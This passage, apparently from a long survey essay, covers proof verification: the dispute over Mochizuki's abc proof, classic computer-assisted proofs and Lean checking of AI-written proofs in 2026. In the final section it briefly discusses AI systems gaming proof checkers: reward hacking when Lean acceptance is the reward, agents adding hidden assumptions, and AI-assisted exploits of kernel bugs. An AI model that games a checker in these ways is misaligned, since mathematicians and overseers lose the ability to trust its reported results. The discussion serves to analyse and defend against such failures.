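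Passages quoted in a comment on *Various and Sundry* show that the report also differs from Scholze and Stix. The team agrees that their identifications are inconsistent and that the correction needed would make the inequality useless for abc. But it thinks Mochizuki's argument compares quantities on one side of the matching, not across it, so the inconsistency doesn't by itself refute his strategy. The strategy depends on a different compatibility condition, which is "not manifestly false" but the team can't prove it. Kedlaya had already concluded that the apparent contradiction in IUT came from a miscommunication.

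Woit, who says he is not an expert, sees no real change since 2018, because the gap is where Scholze and Stix said it was. He is right about the location, but Scholze and Stix also gave a reason why the step can't work, and the LANA report is good evidence that this reason is incomplete. The report's findings about the location and the reason carry more weight because they come from the same people, who had a strong incentive to reach a definite verdict and could question a defender of the theory.

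Kirti Joshi, an arithmetic geometer, also finds fault with both sides. In *Construction of Arithmetic Teichmuller Spaces III* (2024), he credits Scholze and Stix with first noticing that the proof of Corollary 3.12 is incomplete. In classical Teichmüller theory, a single surface can carry many different complex structures. Mochizuki needs something similar for number systems, and Joshi says Mochizuki claimed that these structures exist without establishing it. In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (2025), Joshi says his own papers provide "a robust version" of the theory. If so, Scholze and Stix found a real gap but were wrong to think that the copies couldn't differ in a way that mattered.

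Mochizuki rejects this attempted repair. In a 2025 report that doesn't name Joshi, he compares a series of preprints on these structures to ChatGPT's hallucinations and says their author has published nothing in the two relevant fields. Joshi's credentials are a reason for outsiders to be cautious about his proof, but they don't identify an error in it.

### Who has to explain, and to whom

Three months after the papers appeared, O'Neil, a mathematician who writes the blog mathbabe, argued that people who claim a proof are responsible for convincing others, and that nobody else has a duty to understand it. Mochizuki also appeals to the burden of proof, but places it on his critics. In his 2025 report, he quotes the European Mathematical Society's code of practice, under which mathematicians should announce new theorems only when they believe they can "provide full details in a timely manner".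 He says that Scholze and Stix have never provided such details for their claim that the simplified theory has any bearing on the original, and that they have refused repeated offers to discuss it further.

Anyone who claims that no argument of Mochizuki's kind can work must prove it, but the failure of that proof would not prove the abc conjecture. Someone who says only that Corollary 3.12 doesn't visibly follow from Theorem 3.11 can simply point to the step, and the author must then explain it. Even if Mochizuki refuted every line of the 2018 report, he would still have to explain that step.

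On the Standard View, an author's failure to convince people is only evidence against a proof, and its strength depends on who failed to follow the argument and how hard they tried. It meant very little in 2012, when hardly anyone had read the papers. It means much more after a group of specialists has spent over a year on the theory with one of its leading proponents and got stuck at the same place as earlier readers. The teams that checked Perelman's work didn't get stuck in this way. For O'Neil, an argument that can't readily convince other mathematicians is by definition not a proof. That seems too strong, since it implies that Perelman's preprints gradually became a proof as the experts worked through them.

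Mochizuki blames the failure on vicious cycles. In his 2026 paper, he says the logic of the disputed part is so simple that people feel insulted when he tells them so, or refuse to believe that abc could follow from it. He also says they won't study the theory seriously until they have some confidence in it, which they can't gain without studying it. This plausibly explains why many number theorists gave up, but it doesn't fit the LANA team well, because its members did study the theory seriously.

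Counting experts doesn't help an outsider much here either, because the experts on each side are not independent. Mochizuki says that mathematicians have verified IUT "countless times", but many of the people who vouch for it learned it from him or his close colleagues. Kedlaya says that efforts to understand the theory stalled after 2018 partly because of a widespread belief that Scholze and Stix had found a fundamental inconsistency, which means many sceptics were trusting a report without having checked the papers themselves. The quarrel has also affected mathematicians who took no part in it. Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* describes efforts to bring anabelian geometry out of the dispute's shadow.

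### Whether this is a deep disagreement

In 1985 the philosopher Robert Fogelin argued that people can resolve a dispute by argument only if they share enough background beliefs and ways of settling questions. Where they don't, he called the disagreement deep. The philosopher Andrew Aberdein argues in *Deep disagreement in mathematics* (2023) that mathematicians can disagree deeply, though this seems unlikely in mathematics. Even Edward Nelson and his critics, who disagreed about whether arithmetic is consistent, agreed on what would count as a mistake. Aberdein's case study is the dispute over abc.

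A good reason to resist this conclusion is that the two sides use the same logic and the same set theory, as Mochizuki himself insists. When the writer James Douglas Boyd suggested that IUT avoids contradictions by putting its data in different mathematical "universes", Mochizuki replied that his labels work just like the names S and T for two different objects. Both sides also accept the theorem just before the disputed step, so whether that step follows from it is an ordinary mathematical question.

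Aberdein's description fits the disagreement over how to answer that question much better. Mochizuki thinks that only people who have studied the theory at length are competent to judge it. His critics think that an expert in arithmetic geometry who asks about one step should get an answer she can follow. If competence requires studying the theory until one accepts the step, no competent person can reject it. But a truly new method may never be seriously considered if any respected number theorist's bafflement is enough to defeat a proof. Neither side can use its experts to convince the other, and the journal couldn't settle the dispute because the sceptics didn't trust its choice of referees.

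### Whether Lean could end the dispute

Both Mochizuki and the LANA project have turned to Lean. In October 2025 Mochizuki called the formalisation of IUT straightforward in theory, though it might take several years. His April 2026 plan has five stages:

1. the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12
2. the proof of Theorem 3.11, assuming the first two papers
3. the first two papers, assuming earlier results
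4. those earlier results, which date from 1995 to 2015
5. the numerical estimates

At that point his group was early in the first stage. It had written "skeletal" code for the end of the disputed step, but he did not yet consider the code ready for release. The code starts from what he calls "Theorem 3.11.5", which isn't in the published papers. He created it by moving part of the argument for Corollary 3.12 into an earlier step. Lean can confirm that the corollary follows from Theorem 3.11.5, but a sceptic will ask whether Theorem 3.11.5 follows from Theorem 3.11, and the group was still writing code for that. Axiom's agents created a cruder version of the same problem when they added assumptions to their theorems.

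Mochizuki values Lean less for verification than for communication, as a precise record of his logic that nobody can misinterpret. But he also says that the skeletal code persuades only readers who already understand the basic set-up of IUT. If so, the code can't yet provide what people usually want from a proof assistant, which is a verdict that doesn't depend on the reader.

Boyd doubts that Lean can settle the matter. He argues, in a passage that Mochizuki quotes and attacks, that a programmer can either identify two copies of an object or keep them distinct. Each side could therefore write code for its own version and reject the other's. Mochizuki finds this absurd, because a contradiction either follows from the definitions or it doesn't.

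Boyd is right that people can still argue over the definitions and assumptions in a partial formalisation, but he is wrong about a complete one. The abc conjecture is only about whole numbers, primes and an exponent, so its formal statement is short and easy to check. If Lean accepted a proof of that statement from the standard axioms, nobody would need to agree about labels or universes, because the kernel would have checked every step that used them. After the formalisations of 2026, the size of the job is no longer a serious obstacle. An AI system could translate most of IUT quickly if the arguments are there to translate. If it had to invent the missing step, the result would prove abc without showing that Mochizuki had proved it in 2012.

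A failed formalisation would settle much less. Topaz says that the LANA team can now state its sticking point precisely enough to write it in Lean. Someone might then find a counterexample to that statement, as Axiom's agents did with an assertion in John Walter's 1986 paper. Mochizuki could answer that the team had formalised the wrong statement, and the dispute would then be about the definitions. But to be convincing, he would have to write the right statement in Lean, with a proof that the kernel accepts.

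## Proofs that depend on computer calculation

Readers of Mochizuki's papers got stuck at a step they couldn't follow. In other proofs every step is easy to follow, but there are millions of steps and a computer has carried out most of them. Such a proof isn't surveyable, meaning no person can read and check all of it.

Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, borrow a distinction from the philosopher O. Bradley Bassler. A proof is locally surveyable if someone can check each step, and globally surveyable if someone can see that the steps together prove the theorem. Proofs by computer are usually globally but not locally surveyable. A mathematician may be unable to do 1,482 checks but still understand why they would prove a theorem if they all succeeded.

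Mathematicians use computers in proofs in two ways. One is to calculate cases, after people have shown that the theorem follows if every case comes out right. The reader then has to trust a program written for that one theorem, which may contain a bug that nobody else will run into. The other is to check the logic of a proof, including the steps that people wrote. This requires trusting a proof assistant's kernel, which many other proofs have used. The most famous computer proofs began as calculations, and people later used proof assistants to check their logic too.

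### How Appel and Haken proved the four-colour theorem

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, proved that four colours are enough for any map. Like Alfred Kempe, they started from the smallest map that would need a fifth colour. They then drew up a list of configurations, which are clusters of countries with a stated number of neighbours for each country, and proved two things about it:

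- **Unavoidability.** The smallest map that needs five colours must contain at least one configuration on the list.
- **Reducibility.** That map can't contain any configuration on the list.

These statements contradict each other, so no map needs five colours. Kempe's method had failed for a single country with five neighbours, so Appel and Haken used larger clusters of countries.

They proved unavoidability with a method called discharging. As a small example, assume that exactly three countries meet at every corner of the map. Give each country a charge of 6 minus its number of neighbours, so that a country with five neighbours has a charge of 1 and a country with seven has −1. If the map has V corners, E borders and F countries, the total charge is 6F − 2E, because each border belongs to two countries. Since V − E + F = 2 by Euler's formula and 3V = 2E, this total is always 12.

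Each country with five neighbours now gives a fifth of its charge to each neighbour that has seven or more. The total is still 12, so some country must end up with a positive charge. In the smallest map that needs five colours, every country has at least five neighbours, since Kempe's method handles countries with fewer. A country with five neighbours keeps some charge only if at least one of them has five or six neighbours itself. A country with six starts at zero and stays there. A country with seven becomes positive only if it receives at least six of these fifths, so at least six of the seven countries around it have five neighbours, and two of those must border each other. A country with eight or more can never receive enough to become positive. So the map must contain a country with five neighbours next to one with five or six.

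That is an unavoidable list with only two entries, but nobody has shown that either is reducible. Appel and Haken needed more than 300 discharging rules and a much longer list. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026), they cut the list to 1,936 configurations and then to 1,482. They checked unavoidability by hand.

Appel and Haken used a computer to prove that configurations were reducible, meaning that they can't occur in the smallest map that needs five colours. If a configuration did occur in that map, removing it would leave a map small enough to colour with four. This would colour the ring of countries around the hole, but nobody knows in advance how, so the program checked every possible colouring of the ring. Some of them extend to the countries in the hole straight away. For each of the others, the program looked for a swap of two colours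 along Kempe chains outside the hole that would produce a colouring that extends, whatever the rest of the map looks like. If there was none, it looked for a swap leading to a colouring that it had already shown how to fix, and so on. If it could deal with every ring colouring in this way, the whole map would need only four colours, which is a contradiction, so the configuration was reducible. When this method failed for a configuration, Appel and Haken put something smaller in the hole instead of leaving it empty.

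None of this is difficult, but the number of cases grows quickly with the size of the ring. Gonthier's *Formal Proof* gives about 20 million cases for a ring of 14 countries. Appel and Haken's programs ran for more than 1,200 hours.

### Doubts about the proof and a simpler replacement

Some critics worried that the computer had made a mistake, and others worried that people had. Computer memory in 1976 was a mesh of wires woven by hand, and people asked what would happen if a power surge made the computer miss the one configuration that mattered. Appel recalls in Secco and Pereira that when Haken's son presented the proof at Berkeley, listeners over forty couldn't believe that a proof by computer was correct, while listeners under forty couldn't believe that 700 pages of hand calculation were correct.

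The younger listeners had the better argument. In *The Four-Colour Theorem*, Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (1997) gave both reasons for the lingering doubt and found the hand-checked part "more disturbing", because as far as they knew nobody had independently checked all of it. In the 1980s Ulrich Schmidt, an electrical engineering student, checked some of the details and found an error. Appel and Haken replied in 1986 that it didn't affect the result, and they published a routine for correcting such errors. Granville has heard that each mistake people found needed only a small repair, but that there were so many that few specialists trusted the details.

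In 1993, Robertson and colleagues set out to read Appel and Haken's proof of the four colour theorem, mainly for their own peace of mind. They soon gave up, partly because they would have had to type descriptions of some 1,400 graphs into a computer. Instead, they spent a year writing their own proof along the same lines. It used 633 configurations and only 32 discharging rules. Checking reducibility still required a computer, but they wrote out the proof of unavoidability so that a person could check it in a few months or a computer in a few minutes, and they put their programs and data online. Mathematicians accepted this proof immediately.

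Georges Gonthier, then at Microsoft Research, pointed out that rerunning a program on the same input is poor evidence that its answer is right, because the most common cause of "computer" error is a programmer's mistake, which gives the same wrong answer every time. In 2000 he and his colleagues wrote a formal proof that part of the 1997 code was correct. This left open whether they had correctly specified what the code was supposed to do, so they formalised the whole theorem in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, and finished in 2005.

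Gonthier's team wrote the case-checking program inside Coq and proved once that any configuration it approves is reducible, so their proof doesn't list 20 million cases for each large ring. Coq then ran the program on all 633 configurations. The computer scientist John McCarthy had called for something very similar in his *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986). He argued that the way to make the four-colour proof more convincing was to use the computer more, with a single run of a program and a proof that the theorem is true if the program outputs yes.

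### Tymoczko's argument that mathematics had become partly experimental

In 1979, long before any of these repairs, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the four-colour theorem had changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. His argument, which Secco and Pereira reconstruct, runs roughly as follows:

1. A proof in the traditional sense is convincing, surveyable and possible to formalise.
2. Appel and Haken's proof is convincing and possible to formalise, but nobody can survey it, because no one could check the calculations by hand in a lifetime.
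3. Confidence in the unchecked part comes from trust in computers, which depends on "a complex set of empirical factors". Running the program is therefore a kind of experiment.
4. So either the four-colour theorem has no proof, or the concept of proof has changed to let experiments in.

Mathematicians were treating the four-colour theorem as proved, so Tymoczko concluded that the concept of proof had changed. He called the theorem the first to be known a posteriori, from experience, instead of a priori, by reasoning alone. If he was right, mathematicians would also have to stop claiming that their theorems are more certain than anything in natural science.

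Secco and Pereira point out that Tymoczko uses "survey" loosely, sometimes to mean taking in a proof at a glance and sometimes to mean checking it line by line. Many long proofs written by humans can't be taken in at a glance either, so only the line-by-line meaning sets the proof of the four-colour theorem apart.

Paul Teller rejected the first premise. He thought Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. A good mathematician's argument is still a proof in the ordinary sense even if Teller can't follow it, and he saw no reason to treat a computer's argument differently if it uses the same methods. People may reasonably worry that the computer's argument contains a mistake, but that is a doubt about whether the proof is correct, not about whether it is a new kind of proof. The classification of finite simple groups supports Teller, since even Serre objected to a gap in it,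 not to a new concept of proof.

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that the program introduces an empirical element but denied that this was new. Someone who multiplies two ten-digit numbers on paper relies on having copied the digits correctly and on remembering what to carry. Traditional proofs are full of such calculations, so if trusting a calculation makes a theorem empirical, many theorems were empirical before 1976. This seems right, and it means Tymoczko can claim only a difference of degree between computer proofs and traditional ones. But accepting it also means giving up the idea that mathematical knowledge never depends on experience, and Teller's reply doesn't require us to give that up.

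Tyler Burge defended that idea in 1998. In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, Duede and Davey (2024) agree that Appel and Haken gained a priori knowledge from their program, because it only automated reasoning that people already use. On this view, a mathematician needs a working computer to learn the result, as she needs eyesight to read a printed proof, but neither is part of the reason the theorem is true. They add that this defence fails for a large language model, because nobody can tell whether its internal workings automate human reasoning. They think attaching a proof checker to the model would restore the a priori status of its theorems.

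Swart (1980) held that all mathematical truths are a priori however people reach them, and proposed a new category between conjecture and theorem. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that the four-colour theorem is known only a posteriori, but thought that a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a person's. Prawitz's position shows that reliability depends very little on whether a theorem is classed as a priori or a posteriori. A mathematician deciding whether to use the theorem needs to know how likely the program is to be wrong.

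The word "experiment" is also misleading here. Poonen (2018) separates experimental mathematics, in which computers help people discover or test conjectures, from collaborative proofs, in which people reduce a theorem to cases and the computer works through them. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, makes the same point with the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved. Extensive calculation suggested that it was true, but "absolutely nobody accepts that as a proof". Such calculations covered only some of the zeros, whereas Appel and Haken's program had to cover every case. If it worked correctly, no cases were left to infer from the others.

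### Twelve referees and the Kepler conjecture

Journal editors soon had to decide what to do with a proof that no referee could check in full. In August 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no packing of equal-sized balls is denser than the pyramid greengrocers use to stack oranges. That arrangement fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74%.

Hales and Ferguson divided space into cells in a way that reduced a packing of infinitely many balls to a question about one ball and its immediate neighbours. They drew the neighbours as points and joined those that are close together, which gives a flat graph. Any arrangement that beat the pyramid would have to produce a graph with a long list of special properties. The rest of the proof used three bodies of computer code:

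- One program listed every graph with those properties.
- Another showed, for each graph, that no real arrangement of balls could match it. It replaced the geometric conditions by simpler linear ones and showed that even these couldn't all hold at once.
- The last proved the inequalities the argument needed, nearly a thousand of them in the later version of the proof. It used interval arithmetic, which replaces each rounded number with a range certain to contain the true value, so that rounding can't hide a failure.

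Ferguson and Hales each wrote their own version of the code for the inequalities, in different programming languages, and compared the results.

The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof of the Kepler conjecture to twelve referees. The proof included about three gigabytes of computer files. According to Riehl's *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?*, the referees reported after four years that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check all the computer calculations. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, says more bluntly that they became exhausted and quit. The *Annals* published the proof in 2005, and the full version appeared in 2006, nearly eight years after Hales and Ferguson submitted it.

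The 99% described the referees' conviction and wasn't calculated. Jeffrey Lagarias wrote that they had tested many specific assertions, found them "essentially correct in every case", and become strongly convinced that the approach was sound. Spot checks like these often expose a careless author but easily miss an isolated mistake. Suppose a proof needed a thousand inequalities and exactly one were false. Referees who checked a hundred at random would miss it nine times out of ten.

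Hales announced Flyspeck, a formal proof project, in January 2003. He launched it out of frustration, to bypass the referees. Teams in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi finished it in 2014, after an estimated 20 work-years. The project produced about half a million lines of code, most of it for the proof assistant HOL Light. The main argument takes about five hours to check on a laptop, but the inequalities take about 5,000 hours of processor time.

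The team formalized a revised version of the 1998 proof, which Hales had rebuilt around a better way to divide space that Christian Marchal found in 2007. Hales, Adams and colleagues therefore say in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) that they can't vouch for the original text or its code. They corrected hundreds of small errors, and the most significant error was in the original proof of a step called the main estimate. The referees had been right to believe the theorem, but if their 99% certainty was about the details of the proof, it was too high.

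The formal proof depends on a translation made by hand. The list of graphs comes from another proof assistant, Isabelle, and someone translated the resulting statement into HOL Light, which accepts it as an assumption. A slight error in the translation would leave a gap in the proof even if both programs worked correctly. Hales calls the translation the weakest link in the project, and *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) had given a proof within a single proof assistant as the ultimate aim. However, one translated statement is much easier to inspect than three gigabytes of files.

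### Which doubts people answered and which they dropped

Between 1976 and 2014, mathematicians answered most of the specific doubts about these proofs. Different people ran different programs on different machines, which makes a shared hardware fault very unlikely. The worry about hardware was reasonable, since in 1994 Thomas Nicely discovered, while computing a constant in number theory, that Intel's Pentium chip got some divisions wrong. Robertson and colleagues replaced the 700 pages of hand calculation. Gonthier's proof addressed the possibility of programmer error, and Flyspeck did the same for the Kepler conjecture.

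Nobody has answered the complaint that the proofs are unsurveyable. People still can't check the cases by hand, and the formal proofs added far more steps that nobody will read. Most of Tymoczko's argument also applies to Gonthier's proof, since confidence in it still depends on a computer having worked properly. Mathematicians mostly stopped raising the objection as they got used to computers. They accepted the four-colour theorem in 1997, eight years before Gonthier finished, so his formal proof can't be why. The simpler argument and the public code must have helped, but it also helped that the listeners who had been under forty in 1977 were by then senior members of the profession. Some still want a proof that explains why four colours are enough. Carsten Thomassen, who helped to write the newest computer proof, told Quanta Magazine that he will never stop thinking about a proof that needs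 no computer.

Journals moved the requirement of surveyability from the proof to the program. When the editors of Annals of Mathematics published Hales's proof, they issued a policy for such papers, which the journal's *Editorial Board* page sets out. Referees check the human part of a paper in the usual way. They might not check the computer part line by line, but they examine how the authors guarded against rounding, programming and hardware errors. The code should be "surveyable", meaning that an interested person can easily confirm that it is "essentially operating as claimed". The journal keeps the code, its documentation and its output online. Thomas (2004), in *Welcome to the maths lab*, took the decision to mean that this part of mathematics had become an experimental science. But a successful run is not enough under the policy, because the authors also have to explain why the program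 does what the proof requires.

Other publishers adopted similar rules. The American Mathematical Society's *Guidelines for the Submission, Refereeing and Publication of Computer-Assisted Proofs* (2017) say that independent researchers should be able to examine all relevant calculations. However, they leave the details to each field and say only that source code "may be important". The London Mathematical Society's *Computer Aided Proofs* (2024) is stricter. It requires authors to make commented code available and to say in the paper where they relied on it.

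These rules make it possible to check a calculation but don't ensure that anyone does. Granville did check James Maynard's work on gaps between primes, which depended on a computed polynomial in 105 variables. He suspected that Maynard's persuasive writing might conceal a mistake, so he repeated the calculation, then tried variations of it, and ended up convinced. Klowden and Tao say that as papers get longer and rely more on computers, only the most prominent results are sure to be checked this carefully.

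In the newest proof of the four-colour theorem, code is part of the argument from the start. In *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations*, Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues (2026) prove the stronger result that the number of separate places where one can simplify a map grows in proportion to its size. This gives a much faster way to colour large maps. They use more than 8,200 configurations, and some of their lemmas are statements that a particular C++ program, given a particular input, produces a particular output. A reader is meant to check the mathematical description of each algorithm, compare it with the code, and then run the code, which takes a couple of hours on a machine with 256 processor cores. Inoue and colleagues also asked Google's Gemini to check the code, but warn that this does not guarantee the code is correct.

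They did not write a formal proof. They say that one would require a proof assistant with an accepted formal account of C++, and that only an efficient language of this kind can handle so large a calculation. Gonthier avoided the problem by writing his program inside Coq, but his calculation was much smaller. For now, readers have to trust the C++ code, much as readers in 1997 trusted Robertson and colleagues' programs. If the code contains a bug, the stronger result and the faster colouring method may fail, but Gonthier's formal proof of the four-colour theorem will be unaffected.

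## What a machine-checked proof establishes

Gonthier's formal proof of the four-colour theorem depends on a proof assistant's kernel, and most of the large AI-written proofs of 2026 depend on Lean's kernel in the same way. "The proof is checked in Lean" sounds like one claim, but Kevin Buzzard, writing on Xena on 12 November 2026, split it into four questions:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem that people have in mind?
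2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

These questions matter most when an AI system wrote the code, because probably nobody has read it. An AI system that is rewarded whenever Lean accepts its work may also find an easier way to get the reward than proving the theorem.

### The formal statement

Buzzard's first example is two lines of Lean. Slightly adapted, they are:

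```lean
import Mathlib
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop := ∀ x y z k : ℕ, k > 2 → x ^ k + y ^ k ≠ z ^ k
```

The second line states that for all natural numbers x, y, z and k, if k is greater than 2, then xᵏ + yᵏ is not equal to zᵏ. Lean compiles this statement without an error, but it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Fermat's Last Theorem, which it resembles, is about positive numbers.

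The author would soon discover this mistake, because a sound kernel rejects every proof of a false statement. Accidentally making a statement too easy is worse. Suppose the author remembered to require positive numbers but typed x in place of z at the end. The formal statement would then be that xᵏ + yᵏ never equals xᵏ, which is obvious, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it under the name Fermat's Last Theorem.

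Default values can cause subtler mistakes. Lean requires a function to have a value for every input, so library authors supply one where ordinary mathematics has none. For example, Mathlib gives the smallest member of an empty set of natural numbers as 0. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example in which n is defined as the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers. No such number exists, since every natural number is itself plus 0, so a paper that went on to use n would make no sense. A Lean version still compiles, with n silently set to 0.

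Anyone who knows Lean can check a two-line statement in a minute, but some statements depend on much more code. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in algebraic geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, because Mathlib doesn't yet contain the necessary definitions. Mathlib also lacks definitions of sporadic groups needed to state the classification of finite simple groups.

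AI systems have already formalized many statements incorrectly. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated large parts of 26 textbooks into Lean. Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who examined the results. Jack McCarthy looked at a book for which Meta reported that 56% of the target statements were done, and couldn't find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the algebraic geometry code succeeded with the results already in Mathlib and failed with all the others. Meta had tried to check that the translations were faithful, mainly by asking other AI systems.

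Buzzard counts about 38 of OpenAI's October papers whose accompanying code doesn't state the main theorem. One of these papers offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only one of the conjecture's corollaries. OpenAI never said that the code proved the main theorem, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" might easily have assumed it did.

### Compiling the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

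Compiling Lean code runs all its tactics and produces the explicit proofs that the kernel checks. This takes seconds for a short file. In 2026 Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that one of its internal models had written. He put the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of his computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files. The computer ran out of memory, and he told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

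As Buzzard recounts in Xena's *FLT* (2026), the code takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib. It follows a 1995 account of Andrew Wiles's proof by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor. Its argument works only when the exponent is a prime number of at least 17. But other people had already formalised Fermat's Last Theorem for the "regular" primes, which include every odd prime below 37, so the two proofs together cover all the odd primes. The other exponents follow because every exponent above 2 is a multiple of an odd prime or of 4, and Fermat settled the case of 4.

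Buzzard was already 99.9% sure that the theorem's proof was sound, and he wrote that mathematicians learned essentially nothing new about it from the formalisation. The formalisation was better evidence about AI systems, which had translated thousands of pages of difficult mathematics from start to finish. It didn't replace his own five-year project to formalise a more modern proof, because he had also promised a document that would let people explore that proof.

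### Axioms and statement comparison

Code can compile and contain the right statement without proving it. Authors who haven't finished a proof can write `sorry` in its place, and Lean compiles the file with a warning. They can also declare the theorem to be an axiom and then "prove" it by citing the axiom. The command `#print axioms` exposes both tricks, because it lists every unproved assumption that a theorem depends on, even indirectly. Most ordinary mathematics in Lean needs at most three:

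- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: when people group objects into classes, two equivalent objects give the same class.
- `Classical.choice`: from any collection that isn't empty, one can pick a member.

Mathematicians use all of these without comment. A Lean author may also assume, as an axiom, a well-known theorem that would take too long to formalise. In a discussion among Lean users, however, Rute (2025) reckoned that every axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

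A list of axioms doesn't expose every trick. Lean lets authors invent notation, so a line that looks like the Riemann hypothesis could mean something else because of a change made thousands of lines earlier. Rute mentions a simpler trick of putting contradictory assumptions just before the theorem. The theorem is then easy to prove, since anything follows from a contradiction.

A program described in Lean's *Comparator* guards against such tricks. Someone other than the proof's author writes a short "challenge" file, which contains the statement with its proof left blank and imports only libraries that this person trusts. The program then works as follows:

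1. It compiles the challenge and the proposed solution separately, each in a sandbox.
2. It exports both as plain data, so that invented notation no longer has any effect.
3. It confirms that the two statements are identical, along with every definition they depend on.
4. It confirms that the solution uses only the permitted axioms.
5. It runs the whole solution through the kernel.

The person who writes the challenge still has to get the statement right. This is especially difficult if the challenge leaves a definition for the solver to fill in. Suppose the writer asks for a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, hoping for either "true" or "false". A solver can answer "the Riemann hypothesis" and prove the equivalence in one step, and the program will accept this. Lean's documentation therefore requires another check, possibly by a person, whenever a challenge leaves a definition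 open.

### The Lean bug of July 2026

The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", produced with AI assistance. It was wrong, even though it contained no `sorry` and Lean's kernel accepted it.

*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the bug to a check that the kernel left out for one complicated kind of definition. Without that check, a proof could include a meaningless expression and use it to derive a contradiction. Three days after Kumar published his code, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False" and reported the bug. The Lean developers posted a fix within an hour. De Moura stresses that this was a programming mistake and that Lean's logic was not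 at fault.

Kumar's proof had also passed nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. People run a second kernel because two programmers are unlikely to make the same mistake, and nanoda didn't have Lean's bug. But it had a different bug that happened to make it accept the same meaningless expression. Its developers had fixed that bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof.

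Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. If it had, the two kernels offered less protection than two independent referees would. Referees miss different things by accident, whereas an AI system with information about the weaknesses of both kernels can search for an invalid proof that both accept.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, drew a harsher conclusion in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared storing complete proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car that breaks down when the first one does. He also criticized this style of proof assistant for putting too much into the kernel, though he added that people have found soundness bugs in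 Isabelle too.

Evidence against his first point appeared over the next few days. Daniel Selsam at OpenAI searched the Lean kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity and found several more mistakes, all of which Nanoda caught. This shows that a second kernel can catch what the first one misses, although Selsam found the mistakes by looking for bugs, not in false theorems that somebody had believed. Lean's developers seem to share Paulson's concern about complexity, because they have since started to simplify the logic that a kernel has to implement.

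Nobody seems to have caught an AI system cheating in this way on its own initiative. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, writes in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) that he hasn't seen an agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being explicitly asked. But AI systems have become very good at finding such bugs, and nobody would notice one by reading 17 million lines.

### Checkers that come with a proof

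One response was to write more checkers, and by December the Lean community's collection had 36. Breitner wanted a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. On 30 July he asked Claude for a program that would use set theory to justify each of its steps as it ran. After a few weeks it could check a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow for practical use.

He had more success with a checker called con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved correct under his supervision. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), the proof establishes that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In other words, the definitions can be interpreted as sets so that every accepted theorem is true. A contradiction can't be true in any model, so con-leche can't accept one. If the proof is right, con-leche's code can't contain a mistake like the one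 Kumar's disproof exploited. Con-leche is also fast, and checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

The proof assumes that the set theory it uses is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, since Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system capable of ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is correct, which seems circular. This would matter only if the proof happened to rely on a bug in the official kernel, and people can check it with other kernels too.

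Con-leche's proof is about its source code, which a compiler has to turn into instructions for a computer. If Lean's compiler has a bug, the running program may not behave as proved. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into con-ron, a version in Rust, which has a different compiler. He used another tool to prove that con-ron follows the same algorithm. A false proof could pass both versions only if faults in both compilers let it through. Since October 2026, Lean has included con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and another checker called lean4lean, and users can run all four with one command.

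The remaining difficulty is size. De Moura reports that one Lean project already has more than 50 million lines and that people are proposing libraries of over a billion. The current way of running external checkers won't work for projects that large.

### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a four-page note, according to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The 17 million lines of Lean filled 175,187 files. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran checks that same day and posted the results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026):

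| Check | Finished (UTC) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compile every file | 16:43 | No errors |
| Lean's own kernel, file by file | about 18:17 | Accepted all |
| nanoda, on the exported proof | 19:05 | Accepted after 28 minutes |
| con-leche, on the exported proof | 21:19 | Accepted after about 3 minutes |
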